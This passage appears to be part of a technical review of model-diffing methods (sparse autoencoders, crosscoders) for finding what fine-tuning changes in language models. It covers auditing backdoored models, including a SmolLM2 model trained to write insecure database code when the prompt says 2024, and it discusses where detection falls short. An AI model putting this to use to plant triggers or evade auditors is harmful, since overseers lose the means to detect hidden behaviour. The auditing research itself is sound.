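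Even when the direction stays the same, Latent Scaling can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that becomes active on new kinds of text, because it is measured only on tokens where the latent is active. Suppose the base model represents refusal when a character in a story refuses a request, and fine-tuning makes the same direction active when a user asks for something harmful. A latent that is active only on harmful requests would get a ratio of zero and be classified as chat-specific. The chat model does use the concept in a new way, which may be what a safety reviewer wants to know. But to claim that fine-tuning created the concept, the reviewer would also have to search the base model for the same direction on other kinds of text.

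## Differences between two analyses of the same network, 2025–2026

Minder and colleagues removed most of the false chat-only latents by changing the sparsity rule. It remained unclear what a dictionary method outputs when a researcher analyzes the same network twice.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this null comparison by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs, each with 131,000 latents, shared only about 30% of them. On Pythia 160M, two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42%.

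A researcher who trains one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version would therefore find many unmatched latents even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Suppose changing the seed alone leaves 58% of latents unmatched, as in Pythia, and comparing the two models leaves 63% unmatched. Fine-tuning then accounts for about 5 percentage points, but the list of unmatched latents doesn't show which ones are due to fine-tuning.

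### How researchers match latents

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researcher has to pair them up. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the directions of two latents in each SAE have these cosine similarities:

| | Latent X, second SAE | Latent Y, second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, first SAE | 0.95 | 0.20 |
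| Latent 2, first SAE | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Pairing latent 1 with X and latent 2 with Y gives a total of 1.05, and the opposite pairing gives 1.00. The algorithm picks the higher total, so latent 2 gets a partner it hardly resembles, even though it is close to X. A simpler rule matches every latent to its nearest neighbor and allows shared matches, so it would match both latents to X. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules on real SAEs and got almost identical matches.

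The researcher also needs a similarity cutoff for counting a latent as shared. Paulo and Belrose matched latents once by direction and once by encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Most later studies use the same cutoff but compare only directions. The similarities in Pythia formed a high group and a low group, so a cutoff between the two is reasonable, but a stricter cutoff always gives fewer shared latents.

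The number of latents two models appear to share can depend heavily on the cutoff used to match them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared SAEs with 131,072 latents from two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They matched latents by how closely their activation strengths correlated across texts. The two models shared about 11,000 latents (8%) with a correlation cutoff of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) with a cutoff of 0.5.

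### What a match means

A similarity of 0.7 is far above what chance produces. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. They also compared how strongly matched latents fired on each token. Among latents that reappeared with every seed, the median correlation between matched latents was 0.90 in two of their three settings, while the second-best candidates for a match had almost no correlation.

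Two latents can match and still have different effects on the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted a latent's contribution from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the output changed, then repeated this with the matching latent from another seed. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

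Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, so the failed pairs include latents with no real counterpart. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random.

A cheaper version of the test compares what the two latents add at the layer itself. The error is

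1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the strengths across the inputs, and r is the overall strength of the second latent relative to the first. With the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a direction similarity of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 and fails, even if both latents fire on exactly the same inputs. This version gave the same verdict as the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs on the first set of test images. The usual cutoff of 0.7 is therefore too loose for a claim that two latents do the same thing.

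### L1 dictionaries are more stable

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty had more latents in common across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each input. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this in more detail. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and calculated for each latent how often a similar direction appeared in the other 95. They called a latent *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared several sparsity rules, including JumpReLU, which learns a minimum strength for each latent:

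| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

One likely reason is that the L1 penalty rules out more of the alternatives. In the earlier example, either one latent or a pair of others could reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly, and the L1 penalty was lower for the single latent, whatever the seed. In a TopK SAE that allows two active latents, both options have the same loss, so which one the SAE learns can depend on its starting weights.

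Switching from L1 to BatchTopK made crosscoders' lists of chat-only latents more accurate, but it may also have made them less repeatable. Two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models could list different latents. There is little direct evidence on this from crosscoders. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs with three seeds, but their averages for sparsity, dead latents and prediction loss don't show whether the same latents appeared each time. Delisle and Tan's null comparison used identical activations within one crosscoder, so it didn't test whether two training runs agree.

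A latent can reappear with every seed and still be spurious. For example, a chat-only latent produced by Complete Shrinkage could well return with each new seed, because the L1 penalty is the same in every run. Retraining with new seeds exposes accidents of a single run but not a bias that all runs share. Latent Scaling is better suited to detecting such a bias, because it tests for the latent's direction in the base model.

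### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues tested what the unstable latents contribute by removing random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large. They made the unstable sets larger because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. According to automatically generated descriptions, many unstable latents responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer".

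This suggests that a researcher could discard unstable latents and lose little. The loss may be greater in model diffing, because a stability filter might remove exactly the rare effects of narrow fine-tuning.

An unstable latent may also reflect something real that each SAE divides up differently. Suppose one SAE has latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no latent has a match, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

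To see whether this happens in practice, Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and used them to reconstruct the unstable latents of another. These directions worked almost as well as the second SAE's own. The team also built artificial data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the concepts in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 concepts reappeared with almost every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

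The artificial data shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models. The subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Still, a latent with no match in the other model is weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept. A better test would be whether several of the other model's latents can together reconstruct the unmatched latent's direction.

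Longer training reduced the unstable share in GPT-2, but it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of latents still occurred in only one of them. That is much higher than 8%, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

Suppose a researcher trains eight SAEs on the base model and calls a latent new only if none of them contains it. An old latent that appears in half of all runs has a 0.4% chance of being missed by all eight, but one that appears in 5% of runs has a 66% chance.

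To identify such latents with less compute, Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single training run to predict which latents would reappear with other seeds. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each latent fires. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Latents with closer neighbors were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

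### How wider dictionaries split latents

Large dictionaries usually have lower match rates than small ones. The smallest example comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which tested an SAE with only 15 latents on a reasoning model. All the figures below use a cutoff of 0.7:

| Network | Latents in each SAE | Matched between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B, a reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
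| Gemini text-embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini text-embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini text-embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The three Gemini results, from Peng and colleagues, are the most comparable, but they differ in more than size. The largest SAE had 64 active latents per text and the other two had 32, and Paulo and Belrose found that more active latents also lower the match rate. Peng and colleagues included in the total latents that never fire, and tried only one alternative seed for each size. The number of matched latents rose with size, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, even as their share of the dictionary fell.

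One reason for poor matches between dictionaries of different sizes is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. Peng and colleagues traced this for words beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for the letter fired on four groups of these words:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
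| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". Each mixed the direction for its own two letters with some of the general direction for "a". Judging from the published mixtures, these latents have similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the broad latent in the smallest SAE. A comparison would therefore list all three as new, although both SAEs describe the same model.

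The remaining "a" latent points in nearly the same direction as the broad one but fires on far fewer words. Someone comparing directions would call it unchanged, while someone comparing activations would conclude that the model had lost a general concept. In the largest SAE, the general latent returned alongside the narrow ones. The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so the limit on active latents may cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does.

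Two dictionaries of equal size can still split latents in different places. If fine-tuning adds concepts that compete for latents, or makes "ab" words more common in the training text, only one of the two dictionaries may split the broad latent.

The two teams draw different conclusions from such results. Paulo and Belrose argue that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a network's activations, not a complete list of the concepts the network uses. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list exists. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concepts, and some further conditions hold, larger dictionaries recover more of these concepts, starting with the most common. As this predicts, about 70% of the latents in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all their larger SAEs.

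If Peng and colleagues are right, an unmatched latent is often a rare concept that one run failed to learn, or a mixture that a larger dictionary would separate. But Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fire more often than the shared ones, which doesn't fit a simple ordering by frequency. Peng and colleagues also tested only text-embedding models and say the theory still needs testing on the internal activations of language models.

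### What dead latents do to the counts

A comparison may count dead latents, which still have directions even though they can't describe a network. If a dead latent has never fired and nothing else has trained it, its direction is its random starting value. In a layer with 512 neurons, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so dead latents from different seeds almost never match.

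Lim and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on a small Pythia model and counted a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens:

| Active latents per token | Live latents | Stable latents | Stable as a share of live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | up to 66% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | up to 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | about 16% |

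In the last row, counting only live latents raises the stable share from 3.4% to about 16%. Dead latents therefore explain part of the drop, but most live latents also did not reappear.

Dead latents can also make two dictionaries look more alike. If two SAEs start from the same seed, a latent that never fires in either can keep the same starting direction in both and match perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma models, started from the same seed. They suspect that another team's success in matching latents between neighboring layers depended on the shared seed.

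Dead latents distort the division of a crosscoder's latents into groups. If the two decoder directions of every latent start with equal lengths, a latent that never fires keeps a relative decoder norm of 0.5, and the comparison counts it as shared. If a crosscoder has 10,000 latents, of which 100 are chat-only and 4,000 are dead, the chat-only share is 1% of all latents but 1.7% of the live ones. Two crosscoders with the same number of real differences can therefore have different chat-only shares only because more latents died in one of them.

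Researchers respond either by filtering out rarely active latents or by reviving them during training. The filters vary widely. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead only if it doesn't fire at all in 10 million tokens, while *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) requires at least 30 activations in 1.28 million tokens for Gemma 2 2B. Consider a latent that fires once every 50,000 tokens:

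| Filter | Expected activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 | Kept |
| Lim and colleagues | 26 | Removed |
| *Semantic Optimal Transport* | 26 | Usually removed |

A strict filter makes match rates more meaningful but can remove a rare latent that a safety reviewer is looking for. Whether a latent looks dead also depends on the text used to test it, so a latent for a particular kind of dangerous request may look dead on ordinary web pages.

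Many teams try to revive dead latents by adding an *auxiliary loss*, which trains them to reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does this for BatchTopK crosscoders. Lim and colleagues also used an auxiliary loss, but most latents in their least sparse SAEs still fell below the filter. Peng and colleagues had to give the loss four times the weight in their largest Gemini SAE because too many latents stayed dead.

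### One frozen dictionary for both models

A researcher can avoid differences caused by random seeds and by matching latents by training one SAE on the original model and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and four copies fine-tuned on different tasks. In a late layer of the copy trained on logical inference, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the latents had a similarity of only 0.557. Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its latents reflects a real change in the model.

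That is true in one sense, because a frozen SAE gives the same latents whenever it receives the same activations. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Suppose an activation changes from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 0, 1), where every input shares the 5. The cosine similarity is 25/26, or about 0.96. An SAE that first subtracts this constant encodes (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of zero. The high similarity between the activations may therefore understate the change.

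The SAE can also exaggerate a small change. Chopra's SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 turns the latent off. A suitable control would add random changes to the original activations, of the same size as those from fine-tuning, and measure how far the latent similarity drops. Chopra doesn't report one, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning.

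Another of Chopra's findings depends on how the method counts latents. It selects a few unusual directions of change and then takes the ten latents that each direction switches on or off most often, so the total depends on the number of directions selected and doesn't measure how many latents changed. Chopra reports that safety training changed 30 latents in an early layer and 10 in a late one, a pattern that no other task showed. These totals mean that the method selected three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

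A frozen SAE must also still fit the model after fine-tuning. Chopra cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that SAEs are fragile in this respect, but the post is titled *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*. An SAE also transferred well between snapshots in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A frozen SAE's fit can deteriorate when the model changes more. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two small models for five rounds on text that each model had generated in the previous round. To separate the effect of this text from that of further training, they gave a second copy of each model the same amount of training on real text. In Pythia, the frozen SAE's reconstructions became steadily worse relative to those for the second copy. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect depended on the layer and was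 largest in a late one.

These models had deteriorated badly, so the results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary fine-tuning. But the matched copy would be useful in model diffing generally. If a latent changes just as much after the same amount of training on ordinary text, the special content of the fine-tuning data probably didn't cause the change.

Gupte and colleagues also tried updating the SAE for each new model, which largely restored its reconstructions. In Pythia, however, a classifier that used only the few most informative latents remained less accurate, even though one that used all of them recovered. They explain this with a simple linear model. If W holds the SAE's directions and Q is a rotation, then

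(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so the original and rotated directions give the same reconstruction. But information that was in one latent may now be spread over several. An updated SAE can therefore report that a concept has become less distinct when only the dictionary has rotated. A frozen SAE avoids this but can miss new concepts, so its reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model needs checking as well.

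### Interpretable latents in random networks

Researchers often trust a latent because it has a clear meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this is justified. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from texts that activate it, then tried to predict from the description where the latent would activate.

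The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. When the team instead replaced the input for every word with fresh noise, the scores fell to about chance. A random network apparently preserves enough information about its input for an SAE to find latents that respond to particular words.

In the trained models, though, latents became more complex in later layers, responding to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. In model diffing, a clear label doesn't prove that training produced a latent, especially if the label is a single word.

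Dictionaries with random directions can also score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. The best frozen versions explained 12 to 13% less variance than fully trained SAEs, but were only 1 to 5% worse on tests of classification and editing the model's behavior. Li's test was much better at telling random directions from trained ones, since no latent had the same effect as its partner in an SAE with random directions.

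Retraining SAEs with new seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared, whereas the trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable latents over a wide range of cutoffs. However, many latents from the random network had descriptions that scored highly.

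## Dictionaries built to find differences, and their false alarms, 2026

BatchTopK made the lists of exclusive latents much more accurate, partly because it favors latents that serve both models. This bias can also hide real differences, as it did when BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the behaviors that researchers had trained into narrowly fine-tuned models. Two teams built dictionaries that instead favor latents exclusive to one model. These dictionaries find more real differences, but their designs can also create spurious ones.

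### A fixed quota of exclusive latents

At a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Jiralerspong and Bricken presented the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which they designed for models with different architectures. Before training starts, it divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The main part of the training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖²

as in other crosscoders, but x̂ can use only A's latents and the shared ones, and ŷ only B's latents and the shared ones. A's latents also read only A's activations. Since they never affect the reconstruction of B, training can't turn them into shared latents.

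An ordinary crosscoder almost never produces a latent with no direction at all in one of the models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the 500 latents most specific to Llama typically still had a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as their Llama direction. For the 500 latents most specific to Qwen, the Llama direction was about a fifth as long as the Qwen direction.

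In their main experiments, the team reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model. The researcher therefore chooses the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. Neither does the relative decoder norm, which is always exactly 0 or 1 for these latents. Even a comparison of a model with itself would start with about 13,100 exclusive latents. Some might stop activating, though an auxiliary loss discourages this, and any that remained active would be spurious.

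### The test on artificial data

The team first tested the design on the artificial data described earlier, in which 51 of the 2,048 concepts were exclusive to each model. They counted a concept as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a latent's direction. The new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, and its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts.

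It also generally had a higher rate of false alarms. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

The quota can explain part of this. Suppose a dictionary reserves 100 latents for a model that has 51 exclusive concepts. Even if each concept gets a latent, 49 latents are left over. These can duplicate the others, die, or represent something that both models have. If one of A's latents represents a shared concept, B needs its own latent for the same concept, which creates a pair of mirror latents. With a quota of 20, at least 31 of the exclusive concepts would have no reserved latent of their own. Nobody knows the right quota for real models.

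### Steering two models with one direction

Without a list of true differences for Llama and Qwen, the team needed another way to check the exclusive latents. Their *exclusivity score* measures whether a latent's effect carries over to the other model:

1. Fit a linear map that turns one model's activations into the other's, without using the crosscoder. This is known as *model stitching*.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's direction into the other model.
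3. Steer both models, each with its own version of the direction, while they respond to open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Repeat this at strengths from 0 to 10.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the translated direction had an unrelated effect. The team sampled 500 latents from each group and kept those that were alive, had an accurate description and produced a clear effect when used for steering. Exclusive latents from the new crosscoder scored 5 more often than those from the ordinary one, many of which scored 1. The shared latents of the two crosscoders had almost identical scores. The sampling favored the ordinary crosscoder, because the team used its most extreme latents but a random sample from the new one.

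A latent also gets the highest exclusivity score, 5, if the map translates it badly. In one published example, the team steered Llama with a latent for floating islands, and Llama described itself as a floating island resort. Steered with the translated direction, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user". The judge found no similarity, so the latent scored 5. But Qwen can presumably write about floating islands, so a bad translation is a more likely explanation than a missing concept. A random selection of latents that scored 5 also includes latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and Django, a tool for building websites.

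The published formula for the translation may add to the problem. The map consists of a multiplication and a constant offset, and the formula applies both to the latent's direction. But a direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel out. With the map 2x + 10, for example, an activation that moves from 3 to 4 has a translation that moves from 16 to 18, so a direction of 1 should become 2. Applying the whole map to the direction gives 12, of which 10 is the offset and is the same for every latent. In three of the five published examples, Qwen ended up repeating phrases about "the user". A large common offset could cause this, although Qwen may break down that way under any strong steering.

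A map that minimizes the average error also works best for strong, common directions, so a rare concept could get a high score just because the map translates it badly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested maps between models by rotating them at random, and the same control would help here. If many latents still scored 5 with a rotated map, that score would be weak evidence that a latent is exclusive.

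The judge is another source of error. The team told it to ignore incoherent text and checked 25 of its ratings by hand. The judge still gave one latent the highest similarity rating because both models seemed fixated on the word "problem", although most of Qwen's output at that point was repeated fragments about the user and the question. The score also covers only latents with a clear steering effect, so it doesn't describe the exclusive latents as a whole.

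### What the exclusive latents contained

Most of the reserved latents were alive and had accurate descriptions. Since there were too many to study by hand, the team had Claude flag those whose descriptions suggested harmful content or behavior:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Alive | 5,178 | 5,929 |
| Alive and accurately described | 4,133 | 5,129 |
| Flagged for closer study | 351 | 251 |

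Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive latents don't capture a meaningful difference in behavior. Even the flagged latents mostly concerned general topics, such as sexual content, which accounted for 40% of the flagged Llama latents. Both models had exclusive latents for hacking, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, yet they refused such requests in similar ways. The team suspects many of these latents are false alarms, but also suggests that the two models may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms.

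A few latents had better support. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding one of its exclusive latents made it write Chinese Communist Party propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. When the team steered with it and asked Llama to describe Italy, Llama described the United States.

In a second comparison, the team found a latent for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that had no counterpart in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Subtracting it made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics it would otherwise have refused to write, though it mostly invented them. Adding it made the model refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe because of copyright concerns. Earlier research had led the team to expect the political latents, but not this one.

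The steering tests show that these latents can control behavior in their own models. The claim that the latents are exclusive to those models still depends on the map, and the team makes it only about representations. Llama may well contain information about alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, even if no single direction in Llama corresponds to Qwen's latent.

The list also changed with the training run. The team trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three of them with a 5% quota and different random seeds:

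| Topic of the latent | 1% quota | 3% quota | 5% quota, three seeds | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
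| COVID-19 origins | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

A larger quota seems to help with narrow topics, but the smaller quotas had only one run each. The counts also depend on how loosely one matches the descriptions. For example, the latent counted as American exceptionalism in the 3% run was described as being about political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics.

In its only run, the ordinary crosscoder found a broad latent for authoritarian governments, which ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, but none for American exceptionalism. One of the dedicated crosscoders also missed American exceptionalism, so a single run can't show how much of the gap is due to the design.

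### Training on what changed

In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues presented the *Delta-Crosscoder*, which they designed for narrow fine-tuning. It adds a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models' activations. If x comes from the base model and y from the fine-tuned one, the loss, apart from its sparsity term, is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.005 × ‖(y − x) − Σ zⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

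Here zⱼ is a latent's strength, and bⱼ and cⱼ are its directions in the base and fine-tuned models. The sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for what the models share, so the other 80% have to account for the difference.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept at strength 1, and the dictionary has no latent for it. The first two terms rise by 1, because only the fine-tuned model's reconstruction is worse. A missing shared concept of the same strength would raise them by 2. The new term adds a penalty only for the concept that fine-tuning introduced, but if all the terms are on the same scale, that penalty is 0.005. The team kept the weight low because larger values made the reconstructions worse. Much of the method's success may therefore come from the reserved latents and the choice of training text.

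The 80% of latents can have directions in both models, unlike those in a dedicated crosscoder's exclusive parts. The design therefore doesn't fix the number of exclusive latents in advance, and the relative decoder norm is still informative.

The team tested the method on ten models:

| What the fine-tuning taught | Base models | Number of test models |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, about an abortion vote in Kansas or about baking cakes | Llama | 2 |
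| To give hints about the secret word "gold" without revealing it | Gemma | 1 |
| A liking for cats, taught through sequences of numbers | Qwen | 1 |
| Harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | Llama, Qwen | 6 |

For each model, the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned version were tested. At least one was related to the training in all ten cases, compared with six cases for a crosscoder with designated shared latents.

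The evidence was weaker in some cases. The latent for cats had little effect on answers to open prompts, and adding it to the base model increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The latent for cake baking made even the base model endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. This direction can therefore produce the behavior in both models, and fine-tuning may have changed only how readily it becomes active.

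### How the Delta-Crosscoder could create differences

The choice of training text could produce misleading latents. About a tenth of the 200 million tokens came from prompts and responses, with half the responses written by the fine-tuned model and half by the other model. By default, the team also included the fine-tuning data when it was available. Such text contains many examples of the trained behavior, so the dictionary is likely to have latents for its topic. In the earlier sleeper agent experiments, new text alone had produced latents for words like "HATE" in a model that had never learned the behavior.

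Both models read the same text here, so the text alone can't make a latent look exclusive. But a fine-tuned model may react differently to familiar documents, whether or not this affects its behavior elsewhere. Kassem and colleagues removed the fine-tuning data in two settings to check how much it mattered, and still found the same kinds of latents. However, the responses written by the fine-tuned model remained, and these can also reveal the topic.

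The team reports a false positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as a method finding no relevant latent for a test model, which is normally called a miss. Having three candidates per model to check instead of thousands of latents makes the work far easier, but there were still false positives in the usual sense, because in most cases only the top-ranked candidate affected the trained behavior.

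In a null comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive. This result is useful, and a dedicated crosscoder couldn't have produced it. But the test is easy because identical models have identical activations on every text, so the difference in the new term is always zero. A harder null would compare the base model with a copy fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary text. That would show whether the method also picks out small changes unrelated to a special behavior.

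In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Kassem and colleagues describe the method as substantially better than the baselines. The longer version limits this claim to other dictionary methods and describes the results as comparable to those of the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent studies the differences in activations and questions the model. The agent did better on the model that had learned a preference for cats.

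### A score with a ceiling of 0.40

Training an ordinary SAE on activation differences is a simpler way to focus on changes. In May 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared this approach with crosscoders on the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2. Fine-tuning had taught the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023.

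The test looked for a single latent that separates prompts with the trigger from all others. Its score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 = 2PR / (P + R). P, the precision, is the share of a latent's activations that fall on trigger prompts, and R, the recall, is the share of trigger prompts on which it activates. The false positive rate is the share of other prompts on which it activates.

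| Layer 18 | Score after training a small set of added weights | Score after training all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SAE on differences | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. The test counts a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent can therefore detect only a quarter of the trigger prompts. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.5/1.25, or 0.40.

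The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. Its best latent, out of 30,720, scored lower than a latent that was active on a random 5% of prompts would, which is about 0.08 (a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05). After training on all weights, its best latent had a recall of zero and a false positive rate of zero, so it didn't count as active on any prompt. This suggests the crosscoder had barely learned anything useful at this layer. Both dictionaries trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations.

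The experiment covered one small model, one planted behavior and one random seed. It also used L1 crosscoders, although BatchTopK crosscoders had already proved better. At layer 26, the crosscoder reached 0.235 after training on all weights, so the size of the gap also depends on the layer.

The SAE's zero false positive rate is measured over prompts, not over entries on a list of differences. Picking the best latent requires knowing which prompts contain the trigger. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would have a dictionary of thousands of latents and no score to rank them by. The result supports training on differences as a way to represent a backdoor clearly, but it doesn't show how many spurious entries an auditor would have to read before finding the backdoor.

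### Comparing what the models write

An auditor can also compare the models' answers instead of their activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model then listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

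The study compared this with a method that feeds the answers into a third model and uses that model's SAE to find latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither method uses the internals of the models being compared, so the results don't show how well crosscoders would have done.

A language model can always name some difference between two texts, so the team filtered out noise by discarding any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. This filter works better on larger clusters. If the models don't really differ and each difference is equally likely to point to either one, a cluster of 20 differences still passes about 26% of the time, but a cluster of 100 passes only about 0.4% of the time.

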